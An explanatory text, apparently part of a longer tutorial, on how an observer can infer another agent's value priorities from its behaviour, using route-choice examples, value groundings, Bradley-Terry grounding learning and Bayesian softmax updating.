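# Inferring the value priorities of other agents from their behaviour

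## What value priorities are and what it takes to infer them

When two vehicles approach a narrowing road from opposite ends and only one can pass at a time, each driver or driving system has to guess how strongly the other values punctuality over courtesy. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a version in which both vehicles are autonomous and both claim the right of way. Human drivers in such places follow the traffic rules but also weigh courtesy, environmental impact and urgency.

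Inferring value priorities is the general form of that guess. One agent, the observer, watches another, the observed agent, and tries to work out from its behaviour how much weight it gives each of several values when they conflict. The observed agent may be a person, a piece of software or a robot.

A vehicle approaching a road bottleneck can detect what other drivers do, but not why. In *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario*, the drivers who went through first accelerated more often and for longer, and moved towards the centre of the road, while those who went second braked, stopped or moved aside. A driver who brakes may be courteous, nervous or in no hurry. Turn signals indicate a manoeuvre but not the driver's priorities, so *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that an autonomous vehicle must be able to infer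 other drivers' preferences without explicit communication.

### Values, grounding and priorities

In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists six features that all values share, three of which matter most for an observer. Values apply across situations, which separates them from norms and attitudes about particular acts. People also rank values by importance, and their relative importance guides action because almost anything a person does has implications for more than one value. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) uses the phrase "system of value priorities" for the ordered set.

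Schwartz also ties values to feeling, which doesn't help when the agent is a delivery robot. Computer scientists use a simpler notion. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) treats a value as an abstract concept that guides behaviour. At first the value is only a label, such as "efficiency", "fairness" or "safety", and someone has to define it for a particular domain before anything follows from it.

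A grounding specifies how far an option or outcome promotes a given value in a given domain. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write it as a list of functions, one per value, each of which takes an option e and returns a number. For m values, G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)). The same value label can have quite different groundings. For example, fairness may mean balanced give and take in one setting and an equal split of the workload in another. Choosing or learning a grounding is a separate task, so for now we assume that one is available and that the observer and the observed agent share it.

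Value priorities are how much each value counts for an agent when values conflict, stated as a ranking or as weights. A value system is the preference order over options, with ties allowed, that results when the agent combines its grounded values according to its priorities. Some researchers instead use "value system" for the ranking of the values themselves. The distinction between priorities and value system matters because two agents with different priorities can easily have the same preferences over a short list of options.

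### A choice between two routes

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a car trip. Route 1 is short and runs through a congested city centre. Route 2 is a highway that takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. The two values are efficiency, grounded as negative travel time, and sustainability, grounded as negative fuel consumption, so scores nearer to zero are better. The agent in their example gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability. The table adds two other agents for comparison.

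| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, weights 1 and 1 | Total, weights 2 and 1 | Total, weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city) | -1.8 | -2.0 | -3.8 | -5.6 | -7.4 |
| Route 2 (highway) | -2.1 | -1.2 | -3.3 | -5.4 | -7.5 |

With weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, the city route totals -5.6 and the highway -5.4, so the agent takes the highway. This is the less efficient route, but choosing it is consistent with caring most about efficiency. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, and even when the efficiency loss is doubled to 0.6, it is smaller than the sustainability gain.

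The agent's choice of the slow, clean highway does not reveal which value it ranks first, and an observer who concluded that it must put sustainability first would be wrong. Let w be the weight on efficiency divided by the weight on sustainability. The two routes tie when 1.8w + 2.0 = 2.1w + 1.2, which gives w = 8/3, or about 2.67. Every agent below that ratio takes the highway, including those that put sustainability first, those that weight the two values equally, and many that put efficiency first. The observer would have learned more if the agent had driven through the city, because that choice is rational only when w is at least 8/3.

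The weights also have no meaning apart from the grounding, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues urge care on this point. Suppose the observer records travel time in units half as long. The efficiency scores double to -3.6 and -4.2, so weights of 1 and 1 now give the old totals of -5.6 and -5.4. The same agent makes the same choice, but efficiency now appears equally important instead of twice as important.

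### Behaviour as a sequence

Most of the behaviour that an observer can watch is a series of decisions, like driving a route, rather than a single decision, like picking one. The field has a standard vocabulary for such a series. A situation (the technical literature says "state") is where the agent is at a given moment, such as the stretch of road the car is on. An action is what the agent does there, such as turning into one of the stretches that begin at the next junction. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of situations and actions, which in this example is the whole trip. A policy is the rule behind the trip, which gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, for every situation. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and researchers usually assume that the agent seeks a high total.

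Suppose route 1 consists of three stretches, with efficiency scores of -0.5, -0.7 and -0.6 and sustainability scores of -0.6, -0.9 and -0.5. These add up to the route's earlier totals of -1.8 and -2.0. An agent with weights of 2 and 1 gives the stretches rewards of -1.6, -2.3 and -1.7, which add up to -5.6, the same total as before. Weighting each step and then summing gives the same result as summing first and then weighting, so an observer can look for priorities in individual turns as well as in whole trips.

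This convenience rests on three assumptions, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state. How far a trajectory promotes a value must be the sum of how far each of its steps does. The agent must combine its values by adding them up with positive weights. And it must choose by its values, using other considerations only to break ties. They concede that the additive weighting is the most restrictive assumption. It cannot represent an agent that wants to burn fuel, for instance. If the range of options is open-ended, it also cannot represent an agent that refuses to give up any safety for any gain in speed, because every finite weight implies a rate at which the agent would trade one for the other.

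### Actions, goals and policies are different targets

Observers have been modelling other agents for decades without considering values. Albrecht and Stone (2018) survey the methods in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, and comparing the main types of method with the inference of value priorities shows what is distinctive about priorities.

Many methods for predicting an agent's next action reconstruct its policy. The oldest, fictitious play (1951), uses the frequencies of past actions. If a driver took the highway on nine mornings out of ten, the model gives the highway a probability of 0.9 tomorrow. Later methods make the frequencies depend on recent events, look up the most similar past case, or fit a decision tree or a neural network. All of them can predict well in situations similar to those already observed. But as Albrecht and Stone observe, generalising from observed actions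 can be difficult when the agent's preferences are unknown.

Suppose that, in the route example, roadworks slow the highway and lower its efficiency score by 0.5, to -2.6. For the agent with weights of 2 and 1, the highway now totals -6.4 against -5.6 for the city, so the agent switches to the city route. A copy of the agent's old policy, built from its earlier highway trips, would still predict the highway. An observer who knows the agent's weights and the new travel times would correctly predict the switch, even without having seen a trip during the roadworks.

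Albrecht and Stone use the term utility reconstruction for methods that assume an agent maximises an unknown scoring function, estimate that function, and use it to predict the agent's behaviour. Inferring value priorities is a form of utility reconstruction in which the function's terms must also stand for values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that methods which learn rewards from human feedback generally lack this link to values. The learned reward may reproduce the agent's behaviour well without showing which values the agent was weighing against each other.

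Goal recognition, which Albrecht and Stone treat together with plan recognition, means inferring what end state the agent is trying to reach and by what steps. This is valuable for long-term planning, though usually less precise about the agent's next action. It is almost useless for the question about efficiency and sustainability because both routes lead to the same place, so an observer could be certain of the destination without learning how the agent weights the two values.

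Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports tests on simulated agents built on language models, with 36 behavioural profiles and more than 1.5 million behavioural sequences. Classifiers identified what the agents were pursuing with 98 to 100% accuracy, but the best classifier reached only 34% for the agents' belief systems, meaning how they interpreted their objectives. Belief systems in that sense are not quite value priorities, and the 34% ceiling was found only for the classifier sizes tested, so it may not be a general limit. The gap is still very large, and it is in the direction we would expect from the route example.

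### Identifying, estimating, aggregating

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides value inference into three steps. The first is identification, which means determining which values are relevant to a context. The second is estimation, which means working out how each individual prioritises those values. The third is aggregation, which means combining the individual results into a consensus for the group. Aggregation requires choosing an ethical principle, such as staying close to the majority or keeping the consensus from being too far from the most dissatisfied member.

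The subject here is estimation, but mistakes in identifying values carry over into it. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen named Amber who takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules. Her inferred priorities differ noticeably from those of the public as a whole. She may really be unusual, the list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the system may have misread her votes and comments. If the list is incomplete, further estimation will not help, because the right answer is not among the options. An observer at the narrowing road who considers only punctuality and courtesy has the same problem if the other driver has a sleeping child in the back and is mainly trying to avoid hard braking.

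### Asking and watching

Psychologists have long used questionnaires to learn people's value priorities, but Liscio and colleagues object that the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical, and do not reflect real-life behaviour. Surveys also tend to ask about values in general, whereas people's priorities shift with context. Someone who generally ranks freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. According to Schwartz, people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an act would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. Respondents may therefore have no ready answer. Questionnaires are also impractical in some settings, such as traffic.

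Survey answers are hypothetical, whereas an agent that acts actually gives something up for its choice. But inferring values from behaviour is also difficult. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that different values can lead to the same behaviour, that a single behaviour may reflect several values together, and that people make short-term compromises which they later correct.

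People's behaviour follows some of their values more closely than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations to behaviour for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Someone observing drivers would most like to know about their caution, rule-following and consideration for others, which roughly correspond to security, conformity and benevolence, all in the marginal group. The match is loose because benevolence in Schwartz's scheme concerns people close to the agent, not strangers in oncoming cars. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found in a large and varied sample that the relation was stronger the more important a value was to the person. If this holds generally,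 behaviour is most informative about an agent's top priorities and least informative about its lowest. However, their data were people's reports of their own everyday behaviour, not observations by others.

Part of the looseness comes from confusing value traits with value states, which *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) keeps separate. A value trait is how much a value matters to a person in general. A value state is how much it matters during a particular act, and it depends on the situation as well as the trait. To measure states, the researchers asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. This produced reports on 9,416 acts. A habitually courteous driver on the way to a hospital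 may push through the gap. An observer who only has to get past this one car needs to infer the driver's state, while one who will meet the same driver every morning needs to infer the trait, and a single encounter is poor evidence of the trait.

Skimina and colleagues also discuss acts that express a value in some people and its opposite in others. Across a population the two associations cancel out, so the act appears unrelated to values. An observer who interprets such an act the same way in everyone will misjudge many people.

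Liscio and colleagues propose to treat the reasons people give for their choices as evidence alongside the choices themselves. Amber can more easily explain why she supported a particular measure than rank freedom against safety, because the question is about something specific she did. Her reasons are useful evidence if she has some reason to be honest, but Liscio and colleagues warn that people may misreport or deliberately mislead. The method also requires an agent that can talk. When two cars are closing on the same gap, each usually has only the other's behaviour as evidence.

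### What the result has to be like

An estimate of another agent's priorities should be readable by a person, based on evidence, and obtainable without access to that agent's internals.

A description of an agent's value priorities must be readable, which rules out much of what machine learning produces. A neural network can predict every turn a driver makes without showing what the driver cares about. A statement that the driver gives travel time about twice the weight of fuel does show this, as long as it includes the units. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, includes this requirement in her definition of value-aware AI, a system that identifies a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. She acknowledges that research on such explanations remains underdeveloped.

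An observer should claim no more about an agent's value priorities than the evidence supports. After one highway trip, an observer who accepts the scores in the table and the additive weighting can conclude only that the ratio of efficiency to sustainability is at most 2.67. The agent in the example does value efficiency twice as much as sustainability, but the trip is no better evidence for that than for valuing both equally. A reader should be able to trace the claim back to the trips and assumptions behind it.

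Observers who rely on behaviour alone usually do so because they have no access to the agent's internals. An oncoming car may run another manufacturer's software, and a human driver has no source code. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study mathematically how this restricts prediction. They assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has yet observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what an outsider can predict from behavioural data alone.

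## Choosing the values and tying them to observable consequences

In the route example, the two values and all their scores were given. In a new domain, an observer needs to list the values that might be guiding the other agent and tie each one to observable consequences.

### Where the list comes from

A ready-made list of values can be taken from psychology. Schwartz's theory names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz says in *Basic Human Values* that people in all cultures recognise them. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence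 (benevolence and universalism). Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts between particular values, such as power and universalism or tradition and hedonism, as near-universal.

The circle helps an observer because evidence about one value is also evidence about its opposite. Someone who repeatedly defers to tradition probably doesn't rank hedonism highly. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports, from findings in 82 countries, that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but that most groups have a similar average order. That order is a sensible first guess about a stranger. A fixed list of values also makes results comparable. The European Social Survey adopted Schwartz's values because researchers had been measuring attitudes to religion, politics and work separately, which gave only a piecemeal picture.

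Liscio and colleagues object that such lists are too generic for practical applications, and that experts drew them up without involving the people concerned. In driving, for example, "security" could mean a long braking distance, locked doors or a reliable arrival time, and "power" may not correspond to anything a driver does at a junction.

The alternative is to draw the values from the context itself. *What Values should an Agent Align with* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called Axies, which starts from people's written opinions about the context. One collection holds about 60,000 comments from a Dutch consultation on relaxing COVID-19 measures. That is too many to read, so a language model converts each comment into a vector of 768 numbers, placing comments with similar meanings close together. The software then shows each annotator the comment farthest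 from everything the group has seen and from the values that annotator has written down. The annotator identifies the value behind the comment and adds it to a personal list or revises an existing entry. For example, one participant's comment that nursing homes should admit visitors again because loneliness kills more people than the virus leads to a value such as "mental health". After working alone, the annotators merge their lists. Each value in the merged list has a name, some keywords and a sentence defining the goal behind it.

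Six annotators, in two groups of three, used Axies to list values for the COVID-19 measures and for sustainable energy policy. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then compared these lists with Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues found the Axies values more specific to the context and better suited to labelling opinions, and the results did not depend on which annotators had applied the method. In an earlier trial with 60 people, reported in *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) had also found that end users could understand the values. With context-specific values, people considering energy policy choose between landscape preservation and energy independence instead of between security and self-direction. The researchers conjecture that the first choice is easier for laypeople and more useful to policymakers.

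Axies needs a large body of written opinion, which is not available for situations such as drivers meeting where a road narrows. An observer could borrow a list compiled by someone else for the same context, but that list would reflect the values of the people who wrote the comments. This matters most when the observed agent is not a person. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with the language model Claude, identifies 3,307 distinct values in the model's side of the conversations. Practical and epistemic values dominate, including ones like "logical coherence" that few lists of human values contain. An observer using only Schwartz's ten values would have no name for much of what such a system expresses.

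### Value taxonomies

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) focuses on how to represent values and leaves open where they come from. Its value taxonomy is a graph with abstract labels such as "fairness" at the top and narrower ones such as "balanced give and take" below. The nodes at the bottom hold properties that a computer can check, such as how a person's requests for help compare with their offers. Each node can have an importance from -1, for something the agent strongly opposes, to 1. A parent's importance must be an average of its children's, so an agent can't rate fairness as vital while rating every concrete form of it as unimportant.

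To score a behaviour, the observer multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies that property, then averages the products. In one example, a community satisfies a property of importance 1 to degree 0.5 and another of importance 0.5 to degree 0.9, so its score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

A taxonomy can accommodate both of the other approaches. Osman and d'Inverno place "equal treatment" under equality and social justice, which Schwartz counts as examples of universalism, and they let stakeholders add values as new contexts arise. But building a taxonomy takes work, because people have to agree on the labels and engineers have to write the properties. Osman and d'Inverno also acknowledge that existing learning methods can't yet handle the full structure.

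When an observer can only watch, a value is worth listing only if the agent's options differ in how far they promote it and the observer can measure the difference. If two routes are equally safe, for example, no number of trips will show how much a driver cares about safety. None of the approaches above applies this further test.

### Writing a grounding by hand

The most direct way to ground a value is to write a formula over measurable features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in two simulations. One uses a Shanghai road network with 714 segments and considers three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. They calculate each segment's fuel cost, discomfort and travel time by multiplying its length by a fixed number for its type of road. For the same length, a primary road has a fuel cost of 12, a discomfort of 30 and a travel time of 14.29, while a residential street has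 20, 1 and 66.67.

Comfort in this network essentially means driving slowly, which is a reasonable definition but not the only one. With this definition, a driver who finds a wide main road more comfortable than a street full of parked cars would appear to care little about comfort.

Their other simulation puts a firefighter in a burning high-rise, with seven possible actions and 1,200 situations that differ in features such as the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants, the state of the equipment and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. Evacuating people scores the full 1.0 on proximity if there is someone to evacuate and the attempt doesn't incapacitate the firefighter, but its score on professionalism drops by 0.2 for every level of fire intensity.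 Preparing equipment scores 0.5 on professionalism and -0.1 on proximity if the equipment isn't ready, and -1 on both if it is.

Rules like these are easy to get wrong. Osman and d'Inverno describe fairness in a mutual-aid app as not asking for more help than one volunteers, but their formula divides a member's requests by their offers and treats a higher ratio as more fair. A member who offers help five times and asks for it once has a ratio of 0.2 and scores -0.8, while one who asks five times and offers once gets a positive score. An observer using this formula would conclude that the most generous members dislike fairness. The firefighter rules contain a similar but smaller error. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but their formula subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter knows it well. This doesn't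 affect their experiment, where the task is to recover whatever rules were used, but it would mislead an observer of real firefighters.

There may be several reasonable, error-free formulas for the same value. Osman points out that economists measure income inequality with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others. She and her colleagues are working with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona to try to base the choice of formula on practitioners' judgements. Doctors look at patient cases, each with an action and its result, and mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four values: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers.

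### Learning a grounding from rated pairs

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also learn groundings from human judgements, but they use a neural network instead of an explicit formula and rely on comparisons between trajectories. They call this value grounding learning and repeat it separately for each value.

They first explain why it isn't enough to watch someone who acts perfectly in line with a value. If that person always chooses action a when a, b and c are available, any scoring that puts a on top fits the behaviour, whether it ranks b above c or below it. Comparing actions in pairs shows which of b and c is better, but not by how much, and the amount matters once the agent adds several values together. The method therefore needs each comparison to include a rating of how much better one action is than the other.

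For a given value, let A(τ) be the true alignment of trajectory τ, meaning how far it promotes the value. The rating of a pair of trajectories τ and τ′ is

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians normally use for the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. Here it gives a deterministic rating of how much better the first trajectory is than the second. A rating of 0.5 means the two are equally good, and a rating near 1 means the first is far better. In the route example, the city route scores 0.3 higher than the highway on efficiency, which gives y = 0.574, and 0.8 lower on sustainability, which gives y = 0.310. Taking log(y / (1 − y)) recovers the exact difference in scores.

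The network takes in the features of each step of a trajectory and gives the step a score. Adding up the scores gives a total for the trajectory, and putting the totals for a pair into the same formula gives a predicted rating p. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the loss over all N pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

For each pair, the loss is lowest when p equals y. An untrained network that scores the two routes equally on efficiency has p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. The loss falls to 0.682 as p rises to 0.574, and increases again if p goes higher. Minimising the loss therefore trains the network to match the size of the gap as well as its direction.

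People can't intuitively supply a rating like 0.574. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum, then substituting those ratings for A in the formula. Ratings of 4 and 3 then give y = 0.73. This makes one step on the rating scale the unit of the value, which is awkward if raters use a ten-point scale for comfort and a five-point scale for efficiency.

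### What the propositions guarantee

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about this procedure. Propositions 1 and 3 suppose that the ratings are exact.

Proposition 1 concerns the trajectories in the training data. Suppose that the network can represent the true scores, that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and that a chain of comparisons connects every trajectory to every other. Then each trajectory's learned total differs from its true total by the same constant. This is because every predicted rating equals the true one at the lowest loss, so the learned difference within each compared pair is correct, and adding these differences along a chain gives the correct difference between any two trajectories. If some trajectories were not connected, each separate group could have its own constant, and comparisons between groups would be meaningless.

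Proposition 2 shows that such constants are harmless. If the true and learned scores differ only by a constant for each value and a positive scale factor shared by all values, then any agent that adds up its values with fixed weights has the same preferences under both groundings. The constants can differ between values because each adds the same amount to every option and cancels out when the agent compares two of them. The scale factor, however, must be the same for all values. Proposition 1 guarantees this because exact ratings fix the size of every difference, but ratings from people who use different scales would not guarantee it.

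Neither result covers trajectories outside the training data, but Proposition 3 does if the true score of a step is a weighted sum of its p features and the network has the same form. In the best case, p + 1 trajectories are then enough to recover the true scores exactly everywhere. The trajectories must be varied enough that the table of their feature totals, with a column of ones added, has full rank. With the three features of the road network, four well-chosen trips would be enough. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that in practice an observer rarely knows whether the scores are linear or which trajectories to choose, so it should expect to need many more.

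### How well it worked

In the firefighter simulation, they generated 10,000 rated pairs for each value from a pool of 9,000 trajectories, each 50 actions long. For the road network, they used 7,000 pairs from 2,500 trajectories. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points. To test the results, they drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether an agent with given weights would prefer the same trajectory under the learned grounding as under the true one. They counted totals within 0.04 of each other as ties.

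| | Firefighter | Road network |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| Rated pairs per value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Sets of weights tested | 6 | 10 |
| Preferences reproduced | 98.7 to 99.5% | 100% |

The road network was easier because the model received the fuel, discomfort and time of each segment as inputs, and the true score for efficiency was the negative of the time. The model only had to learn to put all its weight on one of the three inputs. Proposition 3 covers this linear case.

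The firefighter network had to reconstruct rules with exceptions from ratings of whole sequences, with no ratings for single actions. For example, preparing equipment is good practice the first time but a waste of time the second, and an action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores -1 on both values whatever else it achieves. The network got about 99% of preferences right, which is a good result under those conditions.

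The conditions were still easier than an observer would face in practice. A computer calculated every rating from the true scores, so none was careless or inconsistent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also designed the networks to produce outputs in the same range as the true scores. They acknowledge that real training data would be limited because human experts must produce it, and that they haven't yet tried the method on real sequences of decisions. They also used both simulations to test whether an observer could recover agents' weights, a separate step that takes the grounding as given.

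### A weight means nothing without its units

Proposition 2's requirement of a common scale factor formalises the problem from the two-routes example, where halving the unit of time made an agent's weight on efficiency appear to halve. The reverse mistake is to carry weights over from one grounding to another, which produces wrong predictions. The table keeps the agent's weights at 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability and changes only the grounding.

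| Grounding | City route | Highway | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | -5.6 | -5.4 | Highway |
| 10 added to every efficiency score | 14.4 | 14.6 | Highway |
| Both values doubled | -11.2 | -10.8 | Highway |
| Only efficiency doubled | -9.2 | -9.6 | City route |

Adding a constant or doubling both values does not change the choice, but doubling only one reverses it, even though the routes, the agent and the weights are the same.

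The rate at which an agent trades one measurable thing for another does not depend on the units. Suppose one point of efficiency stands for ten minutes saved and one point of sustainability for a litre of fuel saved. Weights of 2 and 1 then mean that the driver will burn up to two litres to save ten minutes. Measuring time in seconds would change the weights, but the driver would still make the same trade.

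Putting all the values on a similar scale helps with training, but the inferred weights still depend on the scale chosen. In the road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each cost by its highest total on any path. If the city opened a slow road that doubled the longest possible travel time, every trip's efficiency score would halve. Explaining a driver's unchanged trips would then require twice the weight on efficiency relative to the other values.

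### When agents disagree about what a value means

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes one grounding can serve for everyone. They think this is plausible in fields such as medicine, where practitioners largely agree on what autonomy or beneficence requires, but concede that it may fail in a multicultural society.

Tying a value such as fairness to a single observable consequence can fail even among users of one app. Osman and d'Inverno worked on uHelp, which lets people find help with everyday tasks in their social network. Its first community was a group of single mothers who wanted to keep out members who ask for help and never offer any, so to them fairness meant balanced give and take. A later community was made up of volunteers supporting older people, and many of the older people would only ever ask for help. Balanced give and take went against this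 community's values, and its members took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

Suppose a volunteer in the second community agrees to do the shopping for a man who has never helped anyone through the app. She has had fewer tasks than the others this month, so by her community's standard it is fair for her to go, though it takes up her afternoon. Accepting scores 1 on fairness and -0.5 on convenience, and declining scores 0 on both. An observer who learned what counts as fair from the single mothers would score accepting as -1 on fairness, because it helps someone who takes without giving. Accepting then has a negative total for any positive weights, so the observer can't explain her choice.

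That failure would at least be a warning. A wrong explanation that fits her choice is more dangerous. If the observer's list also includes benevolence, and accepting scores 1 on it, her choice makes sense as long as her weight on benevolence is at least as large as her weight on fairness plus half her weight on convenience. The observer concludes that she ranks benevolence above fairness, when she may have accepted purely because it was her turn. Watching her accept a hundred more such requests would make the observer more confident in this conclusion, which would lead to bad predictions. If another volunteer had done less than she had, she might well decline, but the observer would expect her to accept.

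In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) allow individual groundings to differ and measure how well a shared one fits. For each value, every agent compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better or that they are equal. The shared grounding's coherence on a value is 1 minus the proportion of pairs on which its answer differs from an agent's, averaged across agents. They still assume that a society has a shared grounding with coherence close to 1, but the measure lets them check this.

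Coherence is an average, however, so it can hide disagreement by the person being observed. If nine volunteers agree with the shared meaning of fairness on every pair and a tenth disagrees on every pair, coherence is 0.9. An observer of the tenth volunteer should instead use the proportion of pairs on which she disagrees, which is 1. Calculating that proportion requires asking her for comparisons, which an observer can't get from an oncoming car.

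Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies suggest a way round this for an observer who can't ask. It can treat "balanced give and take" and "equal workload" as two values and estimate a weight for each, without deciding in advance which of them is fairness. The second community did much the same when it adapted the app's taxonomy, giving both versions of balanced give and take an importance of 0 and equal workload 0.9. A disagreement about what fairness means then becomes a difference in weights, which the observer can infer from behaviour. However, the observer has more weights to estimate from the same behaviour, and it can separate the two meanings only if it sees the agent in situations where they would lead to different choices.

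## Estimating priorities from single choices

With a list of values and a grounding, an observer can start to estimate weights, even from a single trip. If the driver never makes mistakes, taking the highway means that the driver gives efficiency at most 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. If the same driver goes through the city the next morning and the routes haven't changed, the ratio must also be at least 2.67. Together, the two trips imply a ratio of exactly 2.67, even though a single missed turning could have produced this result.

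*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) shows how to infer an agent's state of mind from its actions, assuming that it acts rationally. In the paper's example, a government that may have tested a vaccine against anthrax buys some anthrax, and the purchase is evidence about whether the vaccine works. The paper adds that the approach extends to an agent's preferences. Estimating weights from everyday choices requires the same kind of inference, but it must also allow for mistakes.

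The standard way to estimate an agent's priorities from a single choice is Bayesian. The observer gives each possible set of weights a probability, called the prior. A choice model gives the probability that an agent with those weights would make each choice. After seeing a choice, the observer raises the probability of the weights that made it likely and lowers the others. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next choice.

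### The softmax choice model

Let U(A) and U(B) be the weighted totals of two options for an agent with weights w. The most common choice model, softmax, sets the probability of choosing A at

P(A | w) = exp(U(A)/τ) / (exp(U(A)/τ) + exp(U(B)/τ)).

The temperature τ determines how random the agent's choices are. When τ is near zero, the agent almost always takes the option with the higher total, and when τ is very high, it picks either option about equally often. In between, it errs more often when the options have similar totals than when one is far better. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry rating used for learning groundings, but here the result really is a probability.

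The result depends only on the difference between the totals, divided by τ. An agent with weights of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1 therefore behaves the same as one with weights of 4 and 2 and a temperature of 2. To fix the scale, the observer can require the weights to add to 1, with w on efficiency and 1 − w on sustainability. The driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability then has w = 0.67, and the two routes tie at about w = 0.73.

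### Updating after two trips

In the route example, the highway's total exceeds the city's by −0.3w + 0.8(1 − w), or 0.8 − 1.1w. Suppose the observer considers only three weights, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, initially treats them as equally likely, and assumes a temperature of 0.2. For w = 0.2, the highway leads by 0.58. Dividing this by the temperature gives 2.9, so the probability of taking the highway is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.9)), or 0.95.

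The driver takes the highway. The observer multiplies each prior probability by the probability of that choice and rescales the products to add up to 1:

P(w | choice) = P(choice | w) P(w) / Σ P(choice | w′) P(w′).

For w = 0.2, this gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.78 + 0.40), or about 0.45.

On the second trip, roadworks lower the highway's efficiency score to −2.6, and the driver goes through the city. The highway's lead is now 0.8 − 1.6w, so the probability of choosing the city is 0.08, 0.50 and 0.92 for the three weights.

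| Weight on efficiency | Prior | Probability of highway, first trip | After first trip | Probability of city, second trip | After second trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The first trip makes a low weight on efficiency somewhat more likely, and the second nearly rules it out. The posterior mean weight goes from 0.50 to 0.42 and then to 0.60, fairly close to the 0.67 of a driver who would make these two choices. If the driver had instead taken the highway again with no roadworks, the probabilities would have become 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, because the observer learns less from a repeated choice than from a new one.

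The observer can also predict choices without settling on one weight. Before the second trip, it could have multiplied the probability of choosing the city under each of the three weights by that weight's current posterior, then added the results to get a 39% chance that the driver would switch.

### The Utility Bayesian Model

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis use this method in *Inferring Hidden Motives* to model how people judge each other's selfishness and generosity. Their setting is the binary dictator game, in which a chooser picks one of two options, each with a payoff for the chooser and a payoff for a passive second player. In the version with human choosers, all four payoffs are random whole numbers from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games.

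If x is the chooser's payoff and y the other player's, the basic utility function is

U = V₁x^γ + V₂y^γ − α max(y − x, 0)^γ − β max(x − y, 0)^γ.

V₁ is the weight on one's own payoff (self-interest) and V₂ the weight on the other player's (altruism). The α term, which the researchers label envy, penalises being behind, and the β term, which they label guilt, penalises being ahead. The exponent γ lets large payoffs count more or less than proportionally to their size.

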